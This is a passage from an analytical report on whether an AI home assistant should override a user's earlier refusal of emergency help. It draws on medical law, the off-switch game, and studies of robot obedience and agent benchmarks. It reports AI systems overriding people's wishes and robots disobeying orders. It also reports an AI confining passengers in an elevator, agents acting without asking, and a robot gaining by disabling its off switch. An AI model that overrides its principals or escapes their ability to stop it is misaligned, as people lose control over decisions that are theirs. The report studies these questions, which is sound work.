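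Under these rulings, a doctor may end a patient's life only if the patient asked for it earlier and is suffering now. Margo would not qualify for euthanasia in the Netherlands, because she is content. The rulings leave open whether her doctors should treat her pneumonia, since refusing a treatment is different from asking to be killed. The rule on behaviour is hard to apply, because a patient who pulls away may want to live or may only be afraid of a needle. The court has also told judges to be restrained in second-guessing doctors' medical decisions.

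The Dutch safeguards need time, which an emergency does not allow. They also rely on the patient surviving if an unsure doctor does nothing, whereas Ana may die if her assistant is unsure and does nothing. The same caution about ending a life on unclear words would therefore favour calling.

### A machine that weighs a refusal

In the 2000s, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson built an early system that weighed a patient's refusal against harm. *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009) begins with a doctor who must decide whether to accept a competent patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons scored both options from −2, for a strong violation of a duty, to +2, for strong support of it. In their example, a patient with long-standing religious objections to medication refuses an antibiotic,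 knowing that he risks complications, which are unlikely to be severe. This report added the last column below, which is not part of their method.

| Option | Respect for autonomy | Avoiding harm | Promoting welfare | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Try again | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Adding the scores favours trying again, but the Andersons report that medical ethicists would accept the refusal, so the machine needs a rule other than addition. The Andersons gave a learning program the ethicists' answers to four of the 18 possible cases of this type, and it derived a principle that gave the right answer in the other 14. Under this principle, a doctor should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any harm or to a severe loss of benefit. A fully autonomous refusal comes from someone who understands the situation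 and is free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear. The doctor should never challenge such a refusal, however serious the harm, so the patient's interests count only when there is doubt about the refusal.

The Andersons then used the principle in EthEl, a system that reminds older people to take their medication. An overseer, usually a doctor, enters the time of each dose, the most harm missing it could do, the most good taking it could do, and how many hours before the harm occurs or the benefit is lost. When a patient ignores a reminder, the case for alerting the overseer grows as the hours pass. EthEl sends the alert once the principle supports it, which happens early if the missed dose could soon cause serious harm.

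EthEl alerts the overseer, who then decides what to do, rather than making the patient take a pill. The alert is a temporary measure that works only if someone is available in time and the patient has not refused the alert itself. Ana refused to have outside help contacted. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) examines the same dilemma in a simulated care home, where an off-site care worker reviews the robot's records several times a week. Those reviews may be frequent enough to deal with some missed pills, but they are too infrequent to deal with a collapse.

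The evidence for the principle is limited. It covers one type of dilemma, and the Andersons took the correct answers from one published discussion that they believed reflected a consensus. They also argued that machines should act only where ethicists agree. That is a sensible limit on what to build, but an assistant already in Ana's kitchen will affect what happens to her whether or not it makes a call.

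Their later paper *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) put the approach into a simulated robot and a real one. In their part of *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the Andersons discuss a patient who asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. If his doctor has told the robot to contact her when he drinks heavily, the robot should do that and not pour the wine. The robot therefore follows the doctor's standing instruction, even though the drink and the health at risk are the patient's own. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* goes further and proposes that a machine may eventually have just one duty, to secure a good enough level of expected welfare. For such a machine, Ana's words would presumably matter only so far as following them did her good.

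### Rules with exceptions

Under a more recent proposal, people settle the conflict beforehand. In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) consider a "carebot" whose user refuses medication. They write each rule as "when A then B unless C", where C is a condition that overrides the rule.

| Medication the user refuses | Urgency | What the carebot should do |
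|---|---|---|
| Critical, such as insulin | High | Give it and call for support immediately |
| Critical, such as an antibiotic | Moderate or low | Wait two hours, then give it and call for support |
| Not critical, such as a vitamin | Any | Do not give it, and count the refusal |
| Not critical, refused ten times in a row | Any | Call for support and restart the count |

Townsend and colleagues arrive at such rules with a decision ladder, a chart that goes up from the first alert to a diagnosis and a choice between goals, then down to the tasks that carry out the choice. The carebot handles the lower steps, such as noticing that a dose is due and that the user has refused it. At the top, doctors, carers, patients and others who know the setting decide whether autonomy or preventing harm should take priority in each kind of case. They should choose as if they did not know whether the rule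 would apply to them. The carebot then carries out their choice without weighing the goals itself.

The researchers had not yet interviewed any of these people, so the four rules illustrate the method and do not show what patients or carers want. The translation into computer code also changed the second rule. The written rule lets the carebot wait when urgency is moderate, but the code applies the exception only when urgency is below medium, so a medium case gets medication within a minute. The carebot must also wait two hours under the written rule, but act within two hours under the code. A user who had agreed to the written rules would have consented to something different from what the machine does.

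More seriously, none of the rules takes account of why the person is refusing. Someone who turns down insulin because she is confused and someone who has decided to stop treatment would both get the injection. A doctor who injected a competent patient against her will could be liable for battery. The format allows further exceptions, though Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be sure of having listed them all. They also note that preventing a minor harm may not justify a grave intrusion on someone's autonomy. For Ana, a designer might write: "When the user is unconscious, call an ambulance, unless she has made a considered refusal that covers this situation." This rule is better, but somebody still has to work out what her refusal covers.

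### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means forcing on people what someone else thinks is good for them. Adults may smoke, make bad investments, and refuse an amputation that would save their lives. Under the interests reading, they keep these freedoms only while they are conscious. Ben can send an ambulance crew away from his door on Monday, but if he collapses on Tuesday, his assistant can bring the crew back because he can no longer object. He gave his refusal for exactly that situation, so a right to refuse is of little use to him if it lapses when he cannot speak.

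The machine's maker also has a business to protect, and it chose the machine's standard of what is good for him and installed it in every home that has the device. The habit of overriding people could spread from emergencies to ordinary life. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) argues that care-home robots should disobey requests that could lead to harm, and its examples include a resident who asks for cigarettes. Sharkey and Sharkey, quoted in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), warn that restraining people for their own safety could gradually lead to "authoritarian robotics". The case in which GPT-4 shut two passengers in an elevator is a small example of how broadly a duty to prevent harm can be applied. People who expect a device to overrule them may also unplug it, and then it cannot help them when they do want help.

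Defenders of the interests reading can reply that a machine should override a refusal only to prevent grave and irreversible harm. The person would still decide about vitamins, therapy sessions and a fourth glass of wine. Interviews in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) suggest that people involved in elder care might draw a similar line. All the groups agreed that a resident's autonomy should come before care, for example when a resident refuses therapy. But one comment, about a case in which staff could not find a resident, was that safety comes first.

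This limit is a good answer to the worry that overriding will spread. It also suits Ana's case, because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. An unwanted ambulance may leave her with a bill and a wasted evening, but she can refuse further treatment once she wakes, whereas she may never wake if no ambulance comes.

The limit does not protect Ben, because his death is also grave and irreversible. It would allow the assistant to override the refusal he cared about most, and it would have allowed Shulman to ignore Mrs Malette's card. An unwanted ambulance is not a small mistake in Ben's case either, because he cannot get back last days spent in a hospital.

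The reply therefore needs a further condition, that the person has made no considered refusal covering the emergency. An assistant that followed both conditions would call for help for Ana, and for Ben if he were choking on bread, but it would leave Ben at home if he collapsed from his illness. A strict defender of the interests reading will object that a considered refusal can still be a terrible mistake about a situation the person had only imagined. That is true, and doctors take the same risk whenever they honour an advance directive.

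## How sure a system must be before it departs from the words

Ana probably did not mean her refusal to cover a collapse, and Ben probably did, but the assistant cannot be certain about either. The four views differ first on how much this doubt should count. Someone who follows the words as given does not need to estimate what Ana meant. Anyone who would let the assistant depart from her words has to say how likely it must be that she meant her refusal to cover a collapse before the assistant refrains from calling.

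### The threshold

Let p be the probability that the person meant the instruction to cover this emergency. D is the loss if the assistant withholds help from someone who had not refused it, and V is the loss if it overrides a refusal that the person did mean. An assistant that calls goes wrong with probability p, so its expected loss (the average over many such cases) is p × V. An assistant that does not call has an expected loss of (1 − p) × D. Calling is the better choice when

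p × V < (1 − p) × D, which is the same as p < D / (D + V).

With D at 100 and V at 10, the threshold is 100/110, or about 0.91. An unwanted ambulance would be much worse for Ben than for Ana, because it could take him away from home in his last days. If V is 60 for him, the threshold falls to 100/160, or about 0.63. All the numbers in this example are invented. The table uses the probabilities from the earlier calculation of what Ana and Ben meant, and adds a guess for Ben choking on bread.

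| Case | p | V | Expected loss from calling | Expected loss from not calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, after two false alarms | 0.10 | 10 | 1 | 90 |
| Ana, if she had ticked "never call" on a form | 0.61 | 10 | 6.1 | 39 |
| Ben, collapsed from his illness | 0.92 | 60 | 55.2 | 8 |
| Ben, choking on bread | 0.30 | 60 | 18 | 70 |

If Ana had ticked the box, the assistant should call an ambulance even though she probably meant to refuse. An assistant that acted only on the most likely meaning of her words would leave her on the floor. The calculation favors calling because it treats leaving her there as ten times as bad as sending an ambulance she did not want.

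D can also vary. If a crew could give Ben only a few more days, D might be 30, and the threshold would drop to a third. The assistant should then leave him alone if p is 0.4, even though he probably had not meant to refuse.

The assistant must also estimate p, for example with inverse reward design or a preference predictor. The best of the three predictors tested on resuscitation choices was right about 70% of the time. If the odds were even beforehand, a prediction of refusal with that reliability would put p at 0.7. The assistant would then still call for help for someone with Ana's losses, but not for someone with Ben's.

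### A countdown

Suppose Ana's remarks about hospitals raise p to 0.8. This is still below 0.91, so calling at once is better than not calling, with an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 = 8. But the assistant could also announce that it will call in thirty seconds unless she tells it not to. Say she answers with probability 0.3, whether or not she meant the refusal. If she answers, the assistant does what she wants and makes no mistake. If she doesn't, it calls anyway, which adds an expected loss of 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. The wait harms her only if she wanted help, which has probability 0.2. The expected loss from counting down is therefore 5.6 plus 0.2 times the harm of the delay, which is lower than 8 only if that harm is below 12.

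The countdown is worthwhile when the harm of delay is less than q × p × V / (1 − p), where q is the chance of an answer. If Ana looks unresponsive, q might be only 0.05, which lowers the limit from 12 to 2. If q stays at 0.3 but p is 0.10, as in the table, the limit is about 0.3, so the assistant should hardly wait at all. Waiting thirty seconds probably does little harm if she has broken a hip and a lot if her heart has stopped, and the assistant may not know which has happened.

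Ben's case is different because the assistant would otherwise not call an ambulance. If he does want one, a late ambulance is still better than none, so asking him has almost no downside. An assistant that plans to respect a refusal should nearly always ask first, while one that plans to override it should ask only if there is time. If neither person answered, the assistant would call an ambulance for Ana but not for Ben.

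In practice, the chance of an answer may depend on what the person meant. Somebody who wants no ambulance has a reason to speak up, whereas somebody who wants one can wait. If the first would answer with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.1, silence would lower p from 0.8 to about 0.69. An unconscious person would be silent either way, so the assistant has to judge whether Ana could have heard the question.

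### Why an answer is worth waiting for

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a robot gains by letting a person stop it. The robot is considering an action but does not know its value to the person, U. It can act at once, switch itself off (which has a value of zero), or tell the person its plan and wait for them to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

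A rational person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so a robot that waits for the person's decision gets the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. In Ana's example, with p at 0.8, a call is worth 100 to her if she wants help and −10 if she meant to refuse. Calling at once is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12 on average. If she can answer reliably and without delay, the average rises to 0.2 × 100 = 20. Asking Ana is therefore worth at most 8, and it is worth nothing if the robot already knows U.

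This argument works only if the person's answer depends on what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who responds at random, so that being switched off gives the robot no information about what the person wants. Waiting then leads to acting in some cases and switching off in others, which on average is no better than always taking the better of the two options. An unconscious person's silence is an extreme case. Waiting is worth 12 minus the harm of the delay if the assistant treats Ana's silence as permission, and zero if it treats her silence as a refusal. Calling at once is at least as good in both cases.

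Many emergencies fall between a clear answer and none, because the person is confused or in pain. For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead, and π′(U) measures how much that probability rises as the action gets better. The last term is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess, multiplied by what that guess is worth. Waiting is therefore most valuable when the robot is unsure and the person chooses well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, since it has a clear task and the child cannot judge whether it is driving badly. A later paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling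 game* (2025), also finds that a robot facing an imperfectly rational person will keep its off switch only if it is unsure what the person wants.

In the original game, the person at the switch is the robot's only source of information. If the robot has other sources, it may do better to disable the switch, learn what it can from them and then decide. An assistant that cannot wake Ana might likewise learn more from her sister than from a countdown. Designers also cannot rely on making a machine very unsure to keep it safe, because such a machine will be of little use to its owner.

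### When the machine's picture of the person is wrong

How well the threshold works depends on how accurately the system estimates p. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) studies robots that estimate what a person wants and sometimes disobey on that basis. In each round of its simulation, the person orders one of ten actions, and the robot carries out that action or another. Every action has ten features, and the robot has to infer from the orders how much weight the person gives each one. The person tends to order good actions but makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake.

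If the robot's model of the person is correct, the best robot of this kind never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better unless the person makes no mistakes. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. People who make more mistakes gain more in the end but wait longer, because their orders are poorer evidence.

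The advantage can disappear if the model is wrong. A robot whose model leaves out some of the features the person cares about disobeys too often and may do worse than one that always obeys. If Ana refused ambulances partly because she fears the bill, and the assistant's model leaves out money, the assistant will treat her refusal as a mistake. Irrelevant extra features are less dangerous, since they make the robot more obedient than it needs to be but still better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues also tried a robot that picks the preferences under which the person's orders would have been most probable. This robot acts the same even if it misjudges how often the person makes mistakes, while that error can mislead the robot that would be best with a correct model.

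Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and, for each one, works out which action it would have chosen if it had seen only that order. A robot that has the right features and acts on the most probable preferences should nearly always choose what the person ordered. If it often chooses something else, it is probably missing features and should keep obeying. In the simulation, robots with missing features did better with this test than without it, and robots with the right features did just as well. The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

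Their advice applies only partly to Ana's case. The simulated person gives each order for the situation at hand, but Ana gave hers eight months before she collapsed. No round in the simulation matters much more than the rest, so a robot that wrongly obeys in one round loses little. The test also needs a series of orders that are safe to obey, and ten requests about the heating would tell the assistant very little about Ana's view of hospitals. The results give good reason to distrust a confident estimate of p, but weaker reason to follow one old instruction when a life is at stake.

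### When language models ask and when they act

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method in which a language model does a calculation much like the countdown. The model lists what the user might want, simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks only if the expected result after an answer, minus a penalty for asking, is better than that of acting now. In a simulated household where an agent had to cook without knowing the user's preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of them. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions.

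In a separate question-answering test, only REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct it afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort rose, apparently because they used the effort to compose an answer. The users in both tests were simulated. REVOIR's reduction in questions would not extend to Ana, who can't correct anything while unconscious.

Agents without such a method often act when they should ask. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), models were given no interpretable task and could act or ask for one. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 81.3 percent of its responses in a household simulation, 36.7 percent in a science simulation and 94.6 percent on a shopping site. How often agents ask seems to depend a good deal on the user's wording. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), when the user wanted to review an action first, agents asked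 a question in 78 percent of cases, mostly to get confirmation. When the user told them to act, they asked in 16 percent. When the task was to find information, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked in more than 5 percent of cases.

A system that applies the threshold must also respond to what is at stake. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task but refuse or ask about the other, which differs by a single change, such as a contradiction in the instructions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs. The models held back correctly 58.5 percent of the time when the task would have changed something in the world and 61.8 percent when it only called for a report, so they were no more careful before acting than before reporting. When the problem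 emerged during the task, agents had seen the evidence and carried on in 74 percent of the failures. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and later ones may do better.

Agents that ask may ask too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, supplied missing information to agents at set points during computer tasks. Agents that lacked the goal itself succeeded at least once in three tries 78 percent of the time when they received it a tenth of the way through, and 50 percent when they received it three tenths of the way through. From seven tenths on, they did no better than the 40 percent they reached without ever receiving it. In a separate test where agents could ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent, on average about halfway through, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

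*HomeLoop* (2026) tested agents in a setting closer to Ana's kitchen, a simulated home with six real hazard alarms and eight harmless or faulty ones. OpenAI's Astra intervened in all fourteen cases, typically within half a second. Gemma 4 31B intervened in only one of the eight false alarms but missed two of the real ones. Every model that caught all six real alarms also intervened in at least five of the false ones. In another task, one of three residents had fallen. Astra passed in both runs, while Gemma found the right person both times but never called emergency services. The counts are small, and they concern alarms rather than refusals. But if the agents people can buy respond to most false alarms, many owners will become as annoyed as Ana and give the same instruction, so there is reason to set p low for all of them.

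### Two tattoos

Doctors have published two cases of men with do-not-resuscitate tattoos on their chests. *DNR Tattoos* (Cooper and Aronowitz, 2012) describes a 59-year-old man with a "D.N.R." tattoo who came to a San Francisco hospital to have his lower leg amputated. When his doctors asked, he told them that he did want resuscitation, though not a prolonged attempt. He had gotten the tattoo years earlier as the penalty for losing a drunken poker game with fellow hospital staff. The doctors recorded his real wishes and suggested that he have the tattoo removed. He declined because he didn't think anyone would take it seriously.

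The other man was unconscious when paramedics brought him to Jackson Memorial Hospital in Miami, so he could not explain himself. He was 70, with breathing problems, a high blood alcohol level and no identification. "Do Not Resuscitate" was tattooed across his chest above his signature. According to Medical Xpress' *US man's tattoo leaves doctors with life-or-death dilemma* (2017), the doctors wrote that the tattoo "produced more confusion than clarity". At first they did not honour it, on the principle of not choosing an irreversible path. They treated him in intensive care for low blood pressure and a build-up of acid in his blood, as Caring for the Ages' *No DNR Tattoo for Me, Thanks* (2018) recounts. They also tried to wake him to ask what he wanted. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, reports that social workers looked for his family.

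The hospital's ethics consultants then advised the doctors to honour the tattoo, since it was most reasonable to infer that it expressed a real preference. According to the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine's *‘Do Not Resuscitate’ Tattoo Raises Ethical Issues*, the doctors wrote an order against resuscitation, and social workers afterwards obtained an official Florida form that matched the tattoo. The man died the next day. ACEP Now's *Do Not Resuscitate Tattoos* (2018), written for emergency physicians, calls the consultants' recommendation questionable. The form shows the consultants were right about this patient, but they gave their advice before anyone had found it. In a story carried by WHYY, Gregory Holt, one of the doctors, said the tattoo "gave us more pause than help".

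Like Ana and Ben, the two men used the same words but meant different things. If the man from San Francisco had arrived unconscious, doctors who took his tattoo literally would have let him die because of a poker game. Two cases cannot show how often such tattoos are sincere, especially since doctors tend to publish unusual cases. In Miami, the signature was some evidence of sincerity, so it would have raised p, though perhaps not enough to remove doubt.

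### Holding actions

The Miami doctors had time to find out more because the man's heart was still beating. Treating his blood pressure kept him alive and left open whether to resuscitate him later. Under the American Medical Association's Code of Medical Ethics, physicians should similarly give urgently needed treatment when the patient cannot take part in the decision and no surrogate or advance directive is available. They may withdraw it once they know the patient's preferences.

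This guidance does not settle what to do about Ana, because the Code also counts oral and informal statements as advance directives, and her sentence might be one. If it is, a physician should check whether it still reflects her values and whether it was meant for a condition like her present one, and the assistant cannot answer either question.

A good holding action lowers V or the harm of delay, or both. Suppose ringing the neighbour counts as a loss of only 2 if Ana meant her refusal, and the neighbour then makes the right decision. With p at 0.8, the expected loss is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, plus 0.2 times the harm of waiting for the neighbour. This is lower than the expected loss of 8 from calling at once if the harm of waiting is below 32. The neighbour is probably the better choice if Ana has a broken hip, but if her heart has stopped, the harm of a fifteen-minute wait may be nearly the full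 100.

The ambulance call can be a holding action if the assistant tells the dispatcher about Ana's instruction. She may wake before the crew arrives and send them away, or the crew may find out more than the assistant could. For Ben, the same call might lead to the treatment and hospital trip he refused, so it does not keep his choice open.

Some research on agents treats the ability to undo an action as a condition for acting without permission. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes that an agent may act if, before the user loses the chance to object, it has observed that each of its assumptions is true, the user has confirmed it, or the agent has told the user about it while the action can still be undone. For example, an agent might cancel a hotel reservation and then mention that a second reservation also matched the request. Ana can neither confirm an assumption nor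 object to one, so under this standard the assistant could call only if what it observed showed that she wanted help. The standard covers only actions, which makes it less suited to emergencies, where failing to act can also do harm.

A test case in *ContextAdapt* (2026) fits emergencies better. A solicitor's client is unconscious in hospital on the last day for filing a document, and the solicitor has clear authority in the matter. The expected answer is to file, because filing protects the client's position without making a strategic choice for him. In a companion case, the client has only missed two calls and there is no deadline, so the solicitor should keep trying to reach him.

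Cardiac arrest usually allows no holding action, because a few minutes' delay often has the same result as withholding resuscitation. When no holding action exists, the assistant has to decide on the evidence it has, and the threshold for departing from the words matters most.

### Why a literalist may reject the calculation

A defender of the literal reading can accept all the numbers and still object to the threshold, because the calculation treats overriding Ana's refusal as a harm, V, that a large enough benefit can outweigh. Even if Mrs Malette's card had put p at 0.99, the rule would have required her doctor to transfuse if D were more than 99 times V, and a doctor who thinks that nothing is worse than a preventable death could easily set D that high. The Ontario Court of Appeal held that the decision belonged to Mrs Malette, without asking how much worse death was than an unwanted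 transfusion.

The company that builds the assistant would also choose D and V. Because it has a business interest in doubting refusals, it could choose numbers under which no refusal ever counts.

Some literalists will accept calculation but want to apply it to policies rather than to single cases. They can point to Milli and colleagues, whose robots sometimes did worse than obedient ones when they misunderstood the person. With the invented numbers, however, calling for everyone still does less harm than obeying everyone. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people who have given Ana's instruction meant it to cover a real emergency. Obeying all 1,000 produces a loss of 500 × 100 = 50,000, while calling for all of them produces a loss of 5,000 if V is 10 and 30,000 if V is 60. To show that obeying is the better policy, the literalist has to add losses that the calculation leaves out, such as the worry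 of people who can no longer rely on a refusal, or the deaths of those who unplug the device because they do not trust it. Those losses may be large, but nobody seems to have measured them.

Even without calculating, someone who would leave Ana on the floor at a p of 0.10 is acting as if overriding a refusal were at least nine times as bad as letting her die. The literalist can reply that the assistant was never entitled to make the choice this ratio describes.

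A compromise would allow the calculation only when some evidence, such as Ana's false alarms, suggests that the person did not have this emergency in mind. A refusal made with this emergency in mind would then be binding, however large D is. The literalist will answer that somebody still has to decide what counts as such evidence, and that Ana never authorized the assistant to decide it.

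## Advance consent in systems already in use

Many people already decide in advance who will judge what their instructions or consent cover, mostly in arrangements with hospitals and sometimes in ones involving machines. These arrangements differ in what the person agrees to, what triggers action, who or what interprets the trigger, and how the person can withdraw.

### Advance refusals in English law

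Section 24 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, lets anyone aged 18 or over who has capacity (the ability to make the decision in question) specify a medical treatment that health professionals must not start or continue once the person has lost capacity. The Act calls this an advance decision. It can be in everyday language, and the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) give the example of writing "tummy" for stomach. An advance decision can only refuse treatment. The mental-capacity lawyer Ruck Keene explains in *Advance Decisions* (2026) that a request for a treatment counts as a past wish, which others weigh when they decide what is best for the patient.

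A person can refuse ordinary treatment orally, but to refuse life-sustaining treatment they must put the decision in writing, sign it before a witness who also signs, and state that it applies even if life is at risk. Courts apply these rules strictly. In one case that Ruck Keene describes, a man frightened of a coming operation gave his sister-in-law a signed letter refusing invasive treatment that would only prolong a life of much reduced quality. He then suffered severe brain damage, but the letter was not a binding advance decision because nobody had witnessed it. Mrs Malette's card was also unwitnessed, so it would not be binding under these rules either.

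Ana and Ben only spoke to their assistants, so neither instruction would bind a doctor in England who was trying to save their lives. Ben could easily fix this by writing his instruction down with his own doctor as the witness. Ana would have had to write, in front of a witness, that she refused treatment even if her life was at risk, and she might well have realised then that she didn't mean it.

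The treating doctors initially decide whether a refusal applies. The treatment must be the one the patient specified, and any circumstances the patient listed must be present. Section 25 adds that a refusal does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances exist which the patient did not anticipate and which would have affected the decision. The first half of this test concerns what the patient had in mind, as the intended reading does, and the second half requires a prediction. Both must be met, so an unanticipated circumstance is not enough on its own. If Ben had written his refusal with his illness in view and then choked on bread, both halves would probably be met. If he collapsed from his illness in the garden instead of in bed, he might not have anticipated the place, but it would hardly have changed his mind.

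When doctors doubt whether an advance refusal is valid and applicable, the law mostly favours treatment. Section 26 protects doctors who treat from liability unless they are satisfied that a valid and applicable refusal exists. It protects doctors who withhold treatment if they reasonably believe that one exists. The Act's Code of Practice suggests that a doctor with genuine doubts is not "satisfied". Ruck Keene would count doubts as genuine only if the professionals had taken steps to investigate them. Anyone can ask the Court of Protection to settle the matter, and while the court decides, the Act lets doctors give life-sustaining treatment or whatever they reasonably believe will prevent a serious deterioration in the patient's condition.

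A hospital cannot use doubt about an advance decision to justify treatment indefinitely, though. Brenda Grant received artificial nutrition and hydration for 22 months against the terms of her advance decision, and the hospital trust paid her family £45,000 to settle the claim.

Withdrawing a refusal is much easier than making one. The person can do it at any time while they have capacity, without writing anything down. A refusal also lapses if the person later gives someone a lasting power of attorney over the same treatment, or does anything else "clearly inconsistent" with the refusal remaining their fixed decision. Ruck Keene gives the example of a patient known as HE, who based her refusal on a faith she later left for Islam.

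The Act sets no expiry date, and one case shows the danger of adding one. XB, a man with motor neurone disease who could move only his eyes, wanted doctors to withdraw life-sustaining treatment once he could no longer communicate. Someone recorded his decision on a form downloaded from the internet, which had a box marked "valid until". By the time a dispute about the form reached a judge, XB probably could not communicate, and the date in the box was days away. If that date had been binding, his refusal would have expired while he was conscious but unable to make another. The judge finished the hearing the day before that date. She found that one of the professionals had filled it in without discussing it with XB, and that he had not meant to set a limit.

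The opposite danger is that a document still records a decision the patient has withdrawn. A judge in a 2025 case pointed out that doctors can't tell from the paper alone whether this has happened, and advised them to ask family or friends. An assistant that had stored Ben's refusal would have the same difficulty, though it might have overheard him change his mind.

### Medical orders and promises to oneself

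A POLST is an American medical-order form for seriously ill patients. A clinician goes through the choices with the patient, or with a surrogate if the patient can't decide, and signs the form. It typically covers whether to attempt CPR if the patient has no pulse and is not breathing, and how intensive other treatment should be. A paramedic can check for a pulse in seconds and doesn't have to work out what a general statement of values implies for the patient. Clinicians sometimes misread these forms, but they have far less to interpret than Ana's assistant does. A patient who changes their mind can cancel or replace the form.

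Unlike an instruction to his assistant, a POLST would also give Ben an order addressed to ambulance crews, who would find it when they arrived. Calling an ambulance would then be closer to a holding action, because the crew would help if he were choking without necessarily giving the treatment he refused.

Unlike all these arrangements, which allow for a change of mind, a Ulysses contract is meant to prevent one. It is named after Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang. In psychiatry, a woman with bipolar disorder might consent in writing, while well, to her psychiatrist admitting and treating her as soon as certain early signs return, even if she objects at the time. The psychiatrist decides whether the signs have appeared, and the woman can withdraw her consent only while she is well.

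Dresser's doubt about whether people can imagine a future illness is weaker here, because the woman may have been through several episodes and seen what she does in them, and so know far more about her next one than Ana knew about lying unconscious. But someone will have to use force on a person who is objecting. The psychiatrist may also mistake an ordinary change of mind for the start of an episode, and her own document will then count against her when she protests.

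Legal systems differ in how far they enforce such a promise, and English law gives it little support. People typically use a Ulysses contract to request treatment, but an advance decision can only refuse it. English law also gives little support to a clause telling doctors to ignore later objections. In a 2012 case, a woman with severe anorexia had signed a refusal stating that behaviour "seemingly contrary" to it should not count as a change of decision. The judge would have found that clause invalid, although the outcome did not depend on it. According to Ruck Keene, an advance decision can't contain a binding instruction to disregard contrary behaviour, because the Mental Capacity Act makes such behaviour a ground for setting the refusal aside.

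It is less obvious whether behaviour should still count once the person has lost capacity. If only earlier acts counted, the rule would be predictable, but doctors might have to withhold treatment from a patient who was begging for it. In *Re PW*, a 2021 case about a Jehovah's Witness, Mr Justice Poole held that words and actions after the loss of capacity can also invalidate a refusal. He added that courts should not strain to find an inconsistency, and that an arguable one is not enough. An earlier judge had thought that a patient's fleeting remarks that she would accept treatment would not cancel her refusal. So if Ben, short of oxygen, whispers "help me", a court might decide that this invalidates his refusal or that he was confused, depending on what else he says and does.

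In England, a valid advance decision can block electroconvulsive therapy even for a patient being treated under the Mental Health Act 1983. In an emergency, doctors can override the decision if the therapy is immediately necessary to save the patient's life or, provided it is not irreversible, to prevent a serious deterioration.

### Machines that act without asking

An implanted defibrillator is a small device under the skin that monitors the heart's rhythm and gives a shock if the rhythm becomes dangerously fast. The patient consents once, before the operation, to every shock the device may later give. The patient can't be asked again before each shock, because the rhythm it treats can cause loss of consciousness within seconds. Doctors and the manufacturer define and program in advance the pattern of heartbeats that triggers a shock. The device interprets only in the narrow sense that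 it has to tell a lethal rhythm from a harmless fast one, and it has no information about what the patient wants. It sometimes misjudges the rhythm and shocks a patient who is awake and in no danger.

This becomes a problem near death. A failing heart may produce the rhythms that trigger the device, so someone dying of cancer can receive painful shocks in their last hours. An order against resuscitation does not prevent this, because it applies to the staff and doesn't change the device's settings. A clinician can switch the shocks off with a programming unit, and a magnet held over the chest will usually suspend them while it stays there. Switching the shocks off does not by itself stop the heart. Patients can ask for this, as they can refuse any other treatment, but they need a clinician's help to withdraw, and somebody has to raise the subject in time.

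Some cars also act when a person does not respond. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect in September 2024, covers systems that help to steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. The car must monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver seems disengaged, the car gives warnings, and if the driver neither responds nor takes the necessary control, it comes to a complete stop. The regulation acknowledges that the monitoring detects only physical signs, so it may miss a driver who is looking ahead but thinking about something else.

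Drivers consent to very little here, because the emergency stop comes with the assistance they switch on. A conscious driver can usually cancel an unnecessary stop easily with the brake, accelerator, steering or transmission. The warnings work like the countdown that Ana's assistant might use, and the system acts if the driver doesn't respond. The difference is that an unresponsive driver at 100 kilometres an hour also endangers other people, which gives regulators a reason to require the stop whatever the driver might have preferred.

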